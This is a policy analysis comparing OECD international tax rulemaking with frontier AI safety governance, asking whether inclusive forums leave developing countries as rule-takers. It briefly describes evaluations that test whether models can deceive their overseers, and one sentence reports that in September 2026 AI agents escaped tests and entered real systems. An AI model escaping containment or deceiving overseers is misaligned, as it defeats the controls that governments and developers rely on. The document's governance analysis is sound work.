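# Whether inclusive international AI safety rulemaking can avoid making developing countries rule-takers

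## International tax rules, AI safety standards and what "rule-taker" means

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, are used almost everywhere but built by a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China. Many researchers and some governments want common safety standards for testing these models, guarding against their misuse and reporting when something goes wrong. Most countries that would be subject to these standards have no frontier developer. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a field in which the same few states and firms hold the computing power, the expertise and most of the influence over the rules. A common answer is an inclusive multilateral body with a seat for every state that wants one. But a seat might not let developing countries shape the standards, and might only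 commit them to standards that others wrote.

AI offers little direct evidence on this question because no near-universal body has yet written binding safety rules for frontier models, but international corporate taxation offers a good deal. For half a century the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, led the writing of rules on how countries tax multinational companies. In 2016 it opened that work to any country willing to join, promised the newcomers an "equal footing", and then negotiated large new agreements with more than 140 members. Few other fields have let so many countries into rulemaking so fast. Tax also resembles AI safety in some relevant ways. The work is highly technical, the companies operate across borders, and one country's lax rules can harm others. The comparison is limited, however, because every country has a tax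 base to defend and companies to tax, while few have anything comparable in frontier AI.

### Taxing a company that works across borders

A hypothetical soft-drinks group has its parent company in a rich country and a bottling company in a poorer one. The bottler earns 100 million dollars a year and spends 80 million on sugar, wages and trucks, leaving a profit of 20 million. Both countries have a plausible claim to tax that profit. The poorer one is the source country, where the income arises, and the rich one is the residence country, where the owner of the income is based. If the source country takes 30% of the profit (6 million) and the residence country takes 25% of the same profit (5 million), the group keeps only 9 million and may regret investing. *The Intellectual Origins of the Modern International Tax Regime* (Mehrotra, 2025) treats this double taxation as the problem that the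 whole international tax system developed to solve.

Countries mostly deal with double taxation through bilateral treaties, which settle which government gives up its claim to tax. These treaties commonly cap the source country's tax on interest, royalties and dividends paid abroad, and let it tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a real local presence, such as a branch. The concessions roughly cancel out when two countries invest in each other equally, but when investment flows mostly one way, the poorer country gives up more than it gets back. The local-presence condition also works less well now that a digital company can sell to millions of people in a country without opening an office there.

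Now suppose the drinks group moves its brand name to a third company, in a country with no corporate tax, and that company charges the bottler 15 million a year to use it. The bottling plant operates as before, but the bottler's taxable profit falls to 5 million, and the source country collects 1.5 million instead of 6 million. The fee is a transfer price, the price that one part of a group charges another. Under OECD guidelines, companies should set it at "arm's length", the price that unrelated companies would have agreed. Unrelated companies seldom license world-famous brands to each other, so tax officials have few real prices to compare and must dispute an estimate with the group's well-paid advisers. A rule like this can hurt a poorer country both through the way it divides the revenue and through the number of specialists it takes to apply.

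Profit shifting, which the OECD calls base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS), means moving taxable profits on paper to places that tax them lightly. Dean, Ryu and Lopez-Flores (2025) recall in *Back to the Future* that President Kennedy was already complaining in 1961 about artificial pricing within company groups, patent licences moved abroad and shifted management fees. The OECD estimates on its *Base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS)* page that governments worldwide lose 100 to 240 billion dollars a year, or 4 to 10% of all corporate income tax revenue. Most of the schemes are legal. Developing countries suffer disproportionately because they rely more on corporate tax than rich countries do.

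### From the League of Nations to the Inclusive Framework

International tax rules date from the years after the First World War, when tax rates had risen sharply and Europe needed foreign capital. In 1920, financial experts from 39 countries met at a League of Nations conference and asked for an international understanding on double taxation (Jogarajan 2020, *The 100th Anniversary of International Institutions and International Taxation*). The League then commissioned a report from four economists, who delivered it in 1923. They came mainly from creditor nations, whose investors had money abroad. According to Mehrotra, Luigi Einaudi of Italy was the only one from a debtor nation, and the others met in Geneva without him.

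Government officials took over the drafting from 1925 and produced the first model treaties in 1928. By then, the rule-taker pattern had already appeared. In a 2021 article for Good Authority, the political scientist Martin Hearson describes how newcomers from lower-income countries tried in 1927 to reopen decisions made in 1925, but found them already settled. Revised models followed in Mexico in 1943 and London in 1946. Jogarajan's *The League of Nations and International Tax in the 1930s* calls the 1928 texts the foundation of today's network of more than 3,000 bilateral treaties.

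After the Second World War, the argument moved for a time to the United Nations. According to Dean and colleagues, Cuba and Argentina proposed in 1953 that only the source country should tax foreign investment in poorer countries. The United States, with British support, defeated the proposals. From the 1960s, the OECD was the centre of tax rulemaking, and it published its own model treaty in 1963. Historians disagree about how sharp a break this was. Dean and colleagues, who want the UN to take the lead in tax, argue that the OECD overturned several decades of rules that were friendlier to source countries. Their main evidence is a United States tax credit that left other countries free to tax American companies first, though its purpose was to help rebuild Europe. Corlin Christensen and Hearson (2019), in *The New Politics of Global Tax Governance*, stress continuity because the OECD inherited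 the League's guidelines and built on them. On either account, most capital-importing countries had no vote in the OECD, which now wrote the standard treaty text. In a 1976 memo that Hearson quotes, a British official wrote that one purpose of treaties with lower-income countries was to "impose acceptable fiscal standards".

International tax rulemaking opened to more countries after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Political leadership passed from the G7, a group of seven rich countries, to the G20, which includes large emerging markets such as China, India and Brazil. Voters were angry about tax avoidance, and in September 2013 the G20's leaders endorsed a plan against profit shifting. Within two years about 46 countries, the members of the OECD and the G20, had agreed on a package of 15 "actions", four of them with minimum standards. Loopholes closed in those countries could stay open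 elsewhere, so in November 2015 the G20's leaders asked the OECD for a framework in which other countries could take part "on an equal footing" if they committed to carrying out the package.

The OECD's *Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2017) sets out two conditions of entry: a country has to commit to the whole BEPS package and pay an annual fee, which is lower for developing countries. In return, it gets some flexibility over deadlines and a place in the committee and working groups that set further standards by consensus. The equal footing therefore applied only to future rules, and a country that joined in 2016 was a rule-taker for the rules of 2015. Staying out did not fully exempt a country either, because members can name an outside country as a "jurisdiction of relevance" and review its compliance with the minimum standards.

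Many countries still accepted the offer. The Inclusive Framework had 82 members at its first meeting, in Kyoto in June 2016. In January 2026 the OECD announced the 148th in *Guatemala joins the Inclusive Framework on BEPS*, which repeated the promise of an equal footing. Corlin Christensen and Hearson compare who took part in successive reforms. Only OECD members took part in revising the transfer pricing guidelines in 1994–1995. In the BEPS project, the G20 set the rules and over 100 countries applied them. Over 100 countries first took part in setting the rules in the talks on taxing the digital economy, which produced the "two pillars" of 2021, so those talks are the real test of the promise.

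The OECD did not spell out what it meant by promising members an "equal footing". Christians and van Apeldoorn (2018), in *The OECD Inclusive Framework*, found the phrase eight times in the framework's first progress report, but no definition. The agreements that new members signed were not public. The phrase could guarantee the same right to attend and object, or it could guarantee a meaningful say, and these are very different promises to a country with two or three international tax specialists.

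### What a frontier AI safety standard contains

Safety standards for frontier AI have no settled form yet, but most proposals combine the same few elements. The first is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers might check whether a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, break into a well-defended computer network, or deceive the people who oversee it. A standard then needs capability thresholds, the levels of performance at which extra duties begin. A model that could walk a novice through making a pathogen would cross the threshold, but one that gives no more help than a textbook might need nothing further.

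The extra duties are safeguards. Some apply to the model's behaviour and use, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring for signs of abuse. Others protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because a thief who copies the file can run the model without the developer's controls. In the most serious cases, the developer would have to delay or cancel a release. A standard can also require the developer to report a serious failure, a theft or a case of misuse to an authority within a fixed time.

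Much of the work of setting AI safety standards is engineering, but somebody also has to choose which dangers to test for, how much risk is tolerable, who runs the tests and which governments see the incident reports. Those choices create winners and losers, much as the choice of a transfer pricing method does in international tax. Okolo and Raji point out that the leading models are often trained on data that underrepresents much of the world. If the required tests are all in English, for example, a model can pass them and still behave badly in Hausa or Khmer, and the people who bear that risk live mostly in countries where no leading model is developed.

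States have several reasons to want common standards. One is that harm from a model can cross borders, since a computer virus or pathogen made with its help can spread beyond the country that licensed the model. Another is competition between states. Corlin Christensen and Hearson describe tax competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government fears that capital will leave if it alone raises its rate. A government that hopes to attract or keep AI companies might similarly be lenient on safety. The pressure is probably weaker in AI, because research teams and data centres are harder to move than a brand name. But some pressure remains, because anyone can download a model with public weights and run it wherever the rules are loosest.

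International AI safety rules could lower or raise costs for poorer countries, and tax officials from those countries would recognise both possibilities. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's tests, to reduce friction and duplicated work. It takes the international bodies for aviation and shipping as models. Small states might gain the most, because they could rely on evaluations they have no means to run. The paper also lists the risk that developed countries will dominate the discussion and latecomers will then face higher compliance costs.

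### Rule-takers and the ladder of influence

A rule-taker is a state that must live by rules it had no effective part in shaping. Campaigners were using the term in tax debates by 2016, when the European debt and development network Eurodad contrasted a club of rich "rule makers" with the developing countries outside it. However, a country can belong to the OECD for decades and still mostly follow rules that others set. Cadzow, Hearson and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusive and Effective International Tax Cooperation*, interviewed 33 officials from 27 countries and left out the large OECD economies to concentrate on "rule takers", but kept several smaller OECD members in the sample.

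A country can become a rule-taker without joining anything. Okolo and Raji expect the EU's AI Act to repeat the "Brussels Effect", in which European Union rules spread to other countries through the pull of the EU market. They also note that large technology companies set standards in practice because everyone else uses what they build. An inclusive body should be judged with this in mind, since a lower-income country that turns down a seat with little influence will usually still face similar rules from a foreign regulator or in a company's terms of service.

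Formal membership is the right to attend, speak and be counted in a body, whether or not this affects the body's decisions. A state has influence when a rule or its results change in the direction the state wanted, and the change would not have happened without it. Two hypothetical cases can illustrate the four steps between membership and influence.

| Rung | In tax | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
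| Being present | An official attends a meeting on a draft pricing rule | An official attends a meeting on a draft testing standard |
| Speaking | She objects that her tax office cannot apply the method | She objects that the draft requires tests only in English |
| Changing a text | The final rule allows a simpler method | The final standard requires tests in the main languages of each market |
| Changing who gains | Her tax office uses the simpler method and collects more | Developers run the tests and fix what they find, and her country's users are safer |

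A country begins to influence a rule when it gets the text changed, and attending and speaking are only means to that end. The change may still have no practical effect. A tax office may never use the simpler method, or AI developers may run the tests and ignore the results. A smaller state can also gain without any influence when a larger one pushes for a provision that happens to suit both.

The definition therefore depends on whether the rule, or its results, would have been different if that state had not taken part. This is hard to establish, partly because the meetings are closed, and without early drafts and minutes an outsider sees only the final text. Christians and van Apeldoorn could not find out how the OECD's tax forums set their agendas or how non-members took part in the discussions.

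A country's influence is also hard to judge when it wants the same thing as powerful states. Rich and poor countries alike lost money to tax havens, as Corlin Christensen and Hearson observe, and both stood to gain from a crackdown led by powerful states. A poor country that supported such a crackdown got what it wanted, but that is almost no evidence of its influence in the talks. The best evidence comes from cases where a poor country wanted something that powerful states did not.

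Organisations that represent developing countries want to show their members results, and the OECD wants to show that inclusion works, so both have reason to give developing countries generous credit for changes to tax rules. For example, *Africa Steps Up to Reshape International Tax Rules*, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), credits African countries, working through the African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), with the inclusion of the "subject to tax rule". This treaty provision lets a source country tax certain payments when the receiving country taxes them very little. The paper adds that African negotiators pressed for a 20% minimum tax and that the talks settled on 15%. Their pressure may have kept the rate from ending up lower, but the final figure alone can't show that without evidence of what other negotiators were asking for.

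Meeting records can also understate a group of countries' influence, because drafters who expect those countries to object may soften a text in advance. Good evidence of influence therefore tends to concern a particular sentence and to include a draft from before the intervention and, ideally, an admission from someone on the opposing side that they gave way.

Newcomers to existing rules are also at a disadvantage. Hearson argues in *Imposing Standards* that they have to make the case for changing the rules, which is harder than defending them. When decisions require consensus, a single determined objector can hold up a change, which favours whoever liked the old rules.

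### Lower-income countries and emerging markets

"Developing countries" include both lower-income countries, which are the smaller and poorer economies, and large emerging markets such as India, Brazil and China. Cadzow and colleagues report that lower-income countries, unlike the large emerging markets, had struggled to change OECD tax standards on anything beyond fairly marginal matters. Counting every success of India or China as a success for "the developing world" therefore makes the Inclusive Framework look much more inclusive than it looks to lower-income countries such as Malawi.

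The two groups also want different things. China has its own multinationals, so it has interests as a residence country as well as a source country. A government with a very large market can act alone and expect companies to accept it, and a large tax administration can handle complicated rules. A lower-income country generally needs rules that a small staff can apply. An episode from the BEPS project shows how these interests can diverge. Argentina and other Latin American countries priced commodity exports using public market quotations, and emerging markets pushed for the OECD's guidelines to recognise the practice. The OECD accepted a diluted version in 2015. OECD and ATAF publications presented this as a gain for developing countries, but African delegations had joined the talks late, and the new text did little to change African tax laws.

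The gap is even wider in AI. China builds frontier models, and any serious standard would regulate its companies. India is developing significant capabilities, as Okolo and Raji note, so it may come to care about keeping room for domestic developers. Most lower-income countries would be affected only as users of AI, and their governments may prioritize different dangers. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy divides risks into four groups: environmental harm, including electronic waste and pressure on water supplies; system-level problems, such as bias and poor data protection; structural problems, such as unemployment and unequal access; and threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. The examples Okolo and Raji give from the strategy do not include pathogens or cyberattacks, the usual subjects of frontier evaluations.

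## Who writes frontier AI safety rules today

As of December 2026, no body for frontier AI combines near-universal membership with rules its members must carry out, as the Inclusive Framework does. Governments discuss AI in a UN forum with very wide membership, a series of summits and a new organisation in Shanghai. Smaller groups have signed declarations on safety and supply chains. Binding safety rules for frontier developers come mostly from the European Union and a few US states.

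### The UN's Dialogue and its Scientific Panel

The widest forum is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* recounts that the General Assembly then passed a resolution setting up the Dialogue and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, more than belong to the Inclusive Framework, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Over 3,000 people took part, including more than 60 ministers.

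The Dialogue cannot make rules. Its main product is a summary of the discussion, which the co-chairs write in their own words and which does not bind any delegation. Its recurring themes include unequal access to AI between countries, developing countries' need for more computing power and skills, human rights, and the protection of children. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an assessment by Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab, concludes that the UN can bring people together but has no authority to turn the talk into enforceable commitments.

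Within those limits, the organisers did more than invite countries to attend. The co-chairs, from the small countries of El Salvador and Estonia, consulted for months beforehand and asked participants how the Dialogue itself should work. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, but Asia includes China, India and Japan, so the figure does not show how much came from lower-income countries. Contributors have been able to give their views, but Aneja and Gupta say it is still unclear how far the organisers will use the suggestions. An outsider would need to compare the submissions with what the next session, in New York in May 2027, takes up to tell whether they changed anything.

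Safety was one of four themes in Geneva, alongside the opportunities of AI, gaps in access and capacity, and human rights. The United States stayed away, which matters more for safety than for the other themes because most of the companies a safety rule would have to bind are American.

The Scientific Panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and its job is to inform governments without telling them what to do. In a preliminary report presented in Geneva, it warned that AI capabilities were improving faster than the methods for managing their risks. The Panel's findings can influence which dangers governments take seriously, and lower-income countries without their own specialists can use them for free. But the Panel cannot set capability thresholds or require tests. Aneja and Gupta criticise the Panel and the Dialogue for describing harms while seldom identifying the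 companies and governments responsible for them.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi and Shanghai

A separate series of summits on AI safety began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Computer Weekly also lists Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya among the 28 countries that signed with the European Union. The signatories agreed to build risk-based policies, including measures for evaluating models and tools for testing their safety. The declaration was not binding, but it dealt with frontier models and had the support of the two most important governments.

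The summit series then widened and moved away from safety. Chesterman recalls in a review essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), that the 2025 meeting replaced "safety" with "action" in its name, and that many attendees found it closer to a trade show. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in 2026. According to *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), more than 80 countries endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration, which aims to "democratise" compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

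Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of endorsing countries roughly tripled while attention to testing dangerous models declined. Many developing countries would not call that a loss, since they may care more about access to compute than about pathogen tests. The decline also had causes besides wider participation. Each host chose its own priorities, and the governments most interested in safety in 2023 had changed their emphasis by 2025. Chesterman notes that Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes over that period.

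China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025. In July 2026, China and other countries, including Russia, Brazil and South Africa, established it as a permanent body in Shanghai with 29 founding members. The United States stayed away from this one too. SAIIA sees the organisation as a way for China to become a rule-maker, and as one of several developments that have made room for alternatives to Western rules.

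The Shanghai organisation has one advantage over the UN Dialogue as a place to write safety standards, because its leading member has frontier developers and could order them to comply. That alone would not give the other 28 founders much influence, since a lower-income member would be negotiating with a single state that launched and hosts the organisation and regulates the companies concerned. SAIIA also doubts that the BRICS group of emerging economies, to which several of the founders belong, will ever agree on a common rulebook, because its members have very different capacities and deliberately regulate differently. It considers collective bargaining over access to chips and compute more realistic.

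### Three declarations from the autumn of 2026

Safety returned to the centre of diplomacy in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped tests and entered real systems. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published an appeal, which appears on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to look into founding a global body that could write standards, help check compliance and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. The appeal stayed open for others to join, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported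 21 countries a day later.

Of all the recent political texts, the Call comes closest to proposing a universal body with real power over frontier AI. But it is a request, and it creates no duty for the companies or for the leaders who signed it. Neither the United States nor China signed, so most of the countries asking for mandatory tests could not order a frontier developer to run them.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a second text in Paris. France published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and five smaller firms. Neither Google nor any Chinese developer signed.

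The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text does not specify who judges what is appropriate. On incident reporting, the signatories agreed to share information and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the text as too weak.

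The Paris text goes further than the September Call in one respect, because developers themselves made promises. It is weaker in others. It cites the Call with approval but leaves out the international institution. Its signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, which helps a country only if it has such an authority. A small state might still use the clause by recognising another country's standard, but it would then be adopting a rule it did not help write.

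The San Francisco Declaration followed on 15 November. It is part of Pax Silica, an initiative the US State Department launched in December 2025 to protect AI supply chains. The ten signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They want to protect "sensitive technology", ranging from software and know-how to raw materials, and infrastructure, including ports and power systems. The declaration does not determine how developers must test their models, though it may affect who can obtain the chips to build them.

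The signatories created no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export controls, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The article also relays a *Financial Times* report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were preparing to sign. But some EU governments feared that Washington's broad wording would restrict their freedom to regulate. Rich countries, too, worry about becoming rule-takers when they do not control the technology in question. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, although China had co-founded its own organisation without the United States four months earlier.

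Pax Silica includes more than its listed signatories. By June 2026 it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind, but reports that critics find it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

The table sorts the signatories of the three texts by the World Bank's July 2025 income groups. The San Francisco list comes from *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

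| Text | High income | Upper-middle income | Lower-middle income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control (as of 21 September) | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates | Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye | Kenya | None |
| Paris Declaration (9 November) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom | None | None | Sierra Leone |
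| San Francisco Declaration (15 November) | Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | None | India | None |

High-income countries account for 32 of the 39 national signatures. Ten high-income countries signed two of the three texts, while no country outside the high-income group signed more than one. Among the other signatories, India, South Africa and Türkiye are large emerging markets, so Kenya, Moldova and Sierra Leone are the clearest examples of lower-income countries.

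Some wording in the first two texts does suit these countries. The leaders behind the Call wanted countries "across all regions" to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and warned against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. The Paris signatories want to make evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions, with help from the existing network of national AI testing institutes. Kenya or Sierra Leone may have asked for these passages, but it is equally possible that Norway or France wrote them in advance to attract African signatures. Without earlier drafts, the wording is weak evidence of influence.

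### Domestic laws with effects abroad

The EU's AI Act is the most developed binding law on general-purpose models. It treats these models as a separate class and places extra duties on those that pose systemic risk, meaning risks large enough to affect a whole society. A company that offers a model in the EU must comply wherever it is based. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found a binding duty to evaluate models only in the EU.

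California's SB 53 regulates developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and focuses on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". The law has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law starts at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any American state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar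 on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026.

These legislatures did not set out to regulate AI for Kenya or Cambodia, but their laws have effects there because developers sell much the same model everywhere. The strength of those effects is disputed, and Schwab and colleagues describe both positions. One is that AI regulation will not have the same effect abroad as the EU's data protection law. Companies rebuilt the systems that handled personal data to comply with that law, and then had little reason to keep a second, weaker system for other markets. With AI, a company can sell an identical model in every country and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else a minimal disclosure. The other position is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and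 making a different model for each market would cost too much.

Both arguments can be right about different parts of a standard. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, users in Sierra Leone get the same protection as users in France. But incident reports go to state officials in California or New York, who have no general duty to share them with Sierra Leone. Foreign laws may therefore give lower-income countries some protection without the information they would need to check it or ask for something different.

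The EU's power over developers is also less secure than the text of the AI Act suggests. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that the Act's implementation has been repeatedly delayed and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The US government can also affect other countries directly by using export controls to restrict their access to American AI.

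Other countries have written a good deal of their own policy, but little of it binds developers. Schwab and colleagues collected provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions they studied covered at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Most of the bodies that evaluate models had no power to act on what they found. The researchers chose places with large markets, regional influence or active regulators, which left out most lower-income countries, so the figures probably make rulemaking worldwide look more advanced than it is.

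Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in the sample. It is unclear whether foreign developers would obey them, but a draft law gives a government a definite position to bring to a negotiation. South Africa shows how hard it can be to produce such a draft. It used its 2025 G20 presidency to argue that developing countries should help write AI rules, but in April 2026 its communications minister had to withdraw the country's own draft AI policy because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. According to SAIIA, the department had used generative AI for the draft without checking the output.

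### Counting who takes part

The most quoted measure of unequal participation comes from the UN's AI Advisory Body, which looked at seven major international AI initiatives in 2024. Chesterman, who was the Advisory Body's principal researcher at the time, points out that every G7 member belonged to all seven, while at least a hundred countries belonged to none. The result depends heavily on the choice of initiatives. Only G7 members can join a G7 agreement, so any sample that includes one will favor the G7.

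The Global Index for AI Safety, which compares 40 countries, found that six had signed all five declarations it treated as key. That is a more moderate picture, but the index leaves out about four-fifths of the world's countries, which are probably less involved than those it includes.

The think tanks New America and the Igarapé Institute reviewed nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023 for the G20. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) reports that two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7% from Latin America and Africa. SAIIA similarly says that fewer than one in ten governance frameworks come from the Global South, but does not explain how this figure was calculated. Such counts give a voluntary guideline the same weight as the EU AI Act. The think tanks' review also ends in 2023, before most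 of the forums and laws described here existed.

Signatures are an especially poor measure of influence because they are now easy to collect. Adding the New Delhi Declaration and the UN Dialogue to the Advisory Body's count would leave far fewer countries outside every initiative, but a country could join both without changing the wording of any safety standard.

Records of who took part in negotiating a text are more useful. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Eleven countries from outside the organisation took part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues report that five were Latin American and none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. Newcomers to the League of Nations' tax talks in 1927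 also joined after the text had been settled.

### Are the widest forums the weakest?

Developing countries may appear to be included only in forums where nothing is decided. The next table lists the international forums in order of size, followed by the domestic laws.

| Forum or law | Participants | Power over frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 delegations | None; it is a place for discussion |
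| New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries | None; a political statement, with access to compute as one aim |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 founding countries | Untested |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | None; a request to companies, governments and the UN |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 countries | None over testing; cooperation on supply chains |
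| Paris Declaration | 9 governments and 9 companies | Voluntary promises, some by developers |
| EU AI Act | 27 member states | Binding on developers that offer models in the EU |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 3 American states | Binding on large frontier developers |

The entries at either end of the table fit the suspicion that smaller groups write stronger rules, but those in the middle suggest that small size alone is not enough. The Paris Declaration has a ninth as many government backers as the New Delhi Declaration and no more legal force. The leaders of 20 countries asked for mandatory testing and an international institution in September, and a smaller group agreed to less in November.

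The EU is a further exception. Its 27 members, including small countries such as Estonia and Latvia, together passed a binding law. The Council of Europe, with 46 members, produced a treaty. Large groups can evidently write binding rules on AI. The EU has influence over developers because they do not want to lose its market, and California has influence because many of them have their headquarters there. Chesterman notes that a small number of companies decide what to build, with which safeguards, and when to release it. A forum's power over safety depends mainly on whether its members can compel those companies to act, and much less on how many members it has.

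This explanation is worse for lower-income countries than the original suspicion, because seats in smaller groups would not solve the problem. Sierra Leone has such a seat, as the only developing country among the governments that signed in Paris, but it has no large market to withhold and no frontier developer to regulate. The UN Dialogue would gain power over developers only if the United States and China accepted its decisions or enough large markets enforced them together, not by meeting more often or voting on its summaries.

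Small groups may still have more influence than their legal powers suggest. Some practitioners cited by Schwab and colleagues expect "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared tests and then market expectations that work much like regulation. The Paris signatories, who include several of the most important developers, have agreed to develop common technical standards. If their methods become routine, other countries will encounter them as established practice. International tax rules developed in a similar order with the BEPS package of 2015.

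California's threshold has already begun to spread beyond the state. Schwab and colleagues used the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from California's SB 53 to decide which countries host a frontier developer. By that measure, France and Canada have none, because Mistral AI's and Cohere's models fall below the threshold.

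## Who sets the agenda

Others began to adopt California's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations because it was already written down when they needed a number. Much of the power to set an agenda comes from having a proposal ready first, and the states that have this power use it long before anyone votes or objects.

Setting the agenda begins with naming the problem. The hypothetical soft-drinks group cost the poorer country revenue by paying a $15 million fee to a company in a tax haven. Treaty limits on what a source country may tax can also cost that country revenue, even when a company makes no attempt to avoid tax. If governments call the problem "profit shifting", their negotiators will work on the fee and leave the treaty limits alone.

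A secretariat or a few well-staffed governments usually write the first paper. The paper defines the terms, sets the scope and lists a handful of options. A country can still propose an option the paper leaves out, but it needs specialists to write the proposal, estimate its effects and find allies. A country that joins after the draft has circulated must also persuade the others to reopen a deal they have already made concessions to reach.

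### The BEPS list of 2013

The OECD released its plan against profit shifting on 19 July 2013, while G20 ministers were meeting in Moscow. Oxfam responded that negotiations on new tax rules had to include all countries "from the very start", according to International Tax Review's *OECD reveals BEPS action plan at G20 meeting in Moscow*. The G20's leaders had already endorsed the plan by late September, when more than 300 officials from over 100 jurisdictions and international organisations met in Paris to discuss it. They also talked about how developing countries could "engage and provide input", International Tax Review's *BEPS* reported.

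The OECD has disputed the charge that it brought developing countries in late. An article giving its view in Tax Journal (2015) maintained that they were "engaged extensively from the beginning" through consultations, and later took part directly. That is compatible with the critics' complaint, because several developing countries began attending the working meetings as observers in January 2015, a year and a half after the list of actions came out. They could comment on how to carry out the 15 actions, but the number had not changed when the project ended. Tax Research UK's *Thoughts on the OECD BEPS process* (2014) had counted 44 governments heavily involved from the start, and warned that anything they settled would be "very difficult to reopen".

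The choice of problem mattered more than the number of actions. The BEPS Monitoring Group, a network of critical tax specialists who follow the project, objected in its *OECD BEPS Scorecard* that the plan aimed to "patch up existing rules" without re-examining their foundation. The first action, on the digital economy, came closest to re-examining it. But its 2015 final report treated the division of taxing rights between countries as a question that went beyond profit shifting, and governments could not agree on a recommendation. The question that many source countries cared about most therefore stayed outside the package they had to accept to join the Inclusive Framework. In February 2016, the Tax Justice Network complained in *OECD invites developing countries to join anti tax avoidance plan* that newcomers could only help implement an agenda that richer countries had already decided.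 The network wanted a separate body, open to all, to set the agenda.

### The G24's "significant economic presence"

The division of taxing rights returned to the agenda within three years, largely because powerful states wanted it there. By the end of 2018, Britain and the United States had each proposed a way to tax companies that sell into a country without having an office there. This time, developing countries also had their own paper, from the G24, a group of developing countries that coordinates on monetary and development questions. India, Colombia and Ghana led the drafting. In *Taxation challenges*, a set of slides for a G24 session, Quinones (2019) called the paper the first substantive option from developing countries in the standard-setting process.

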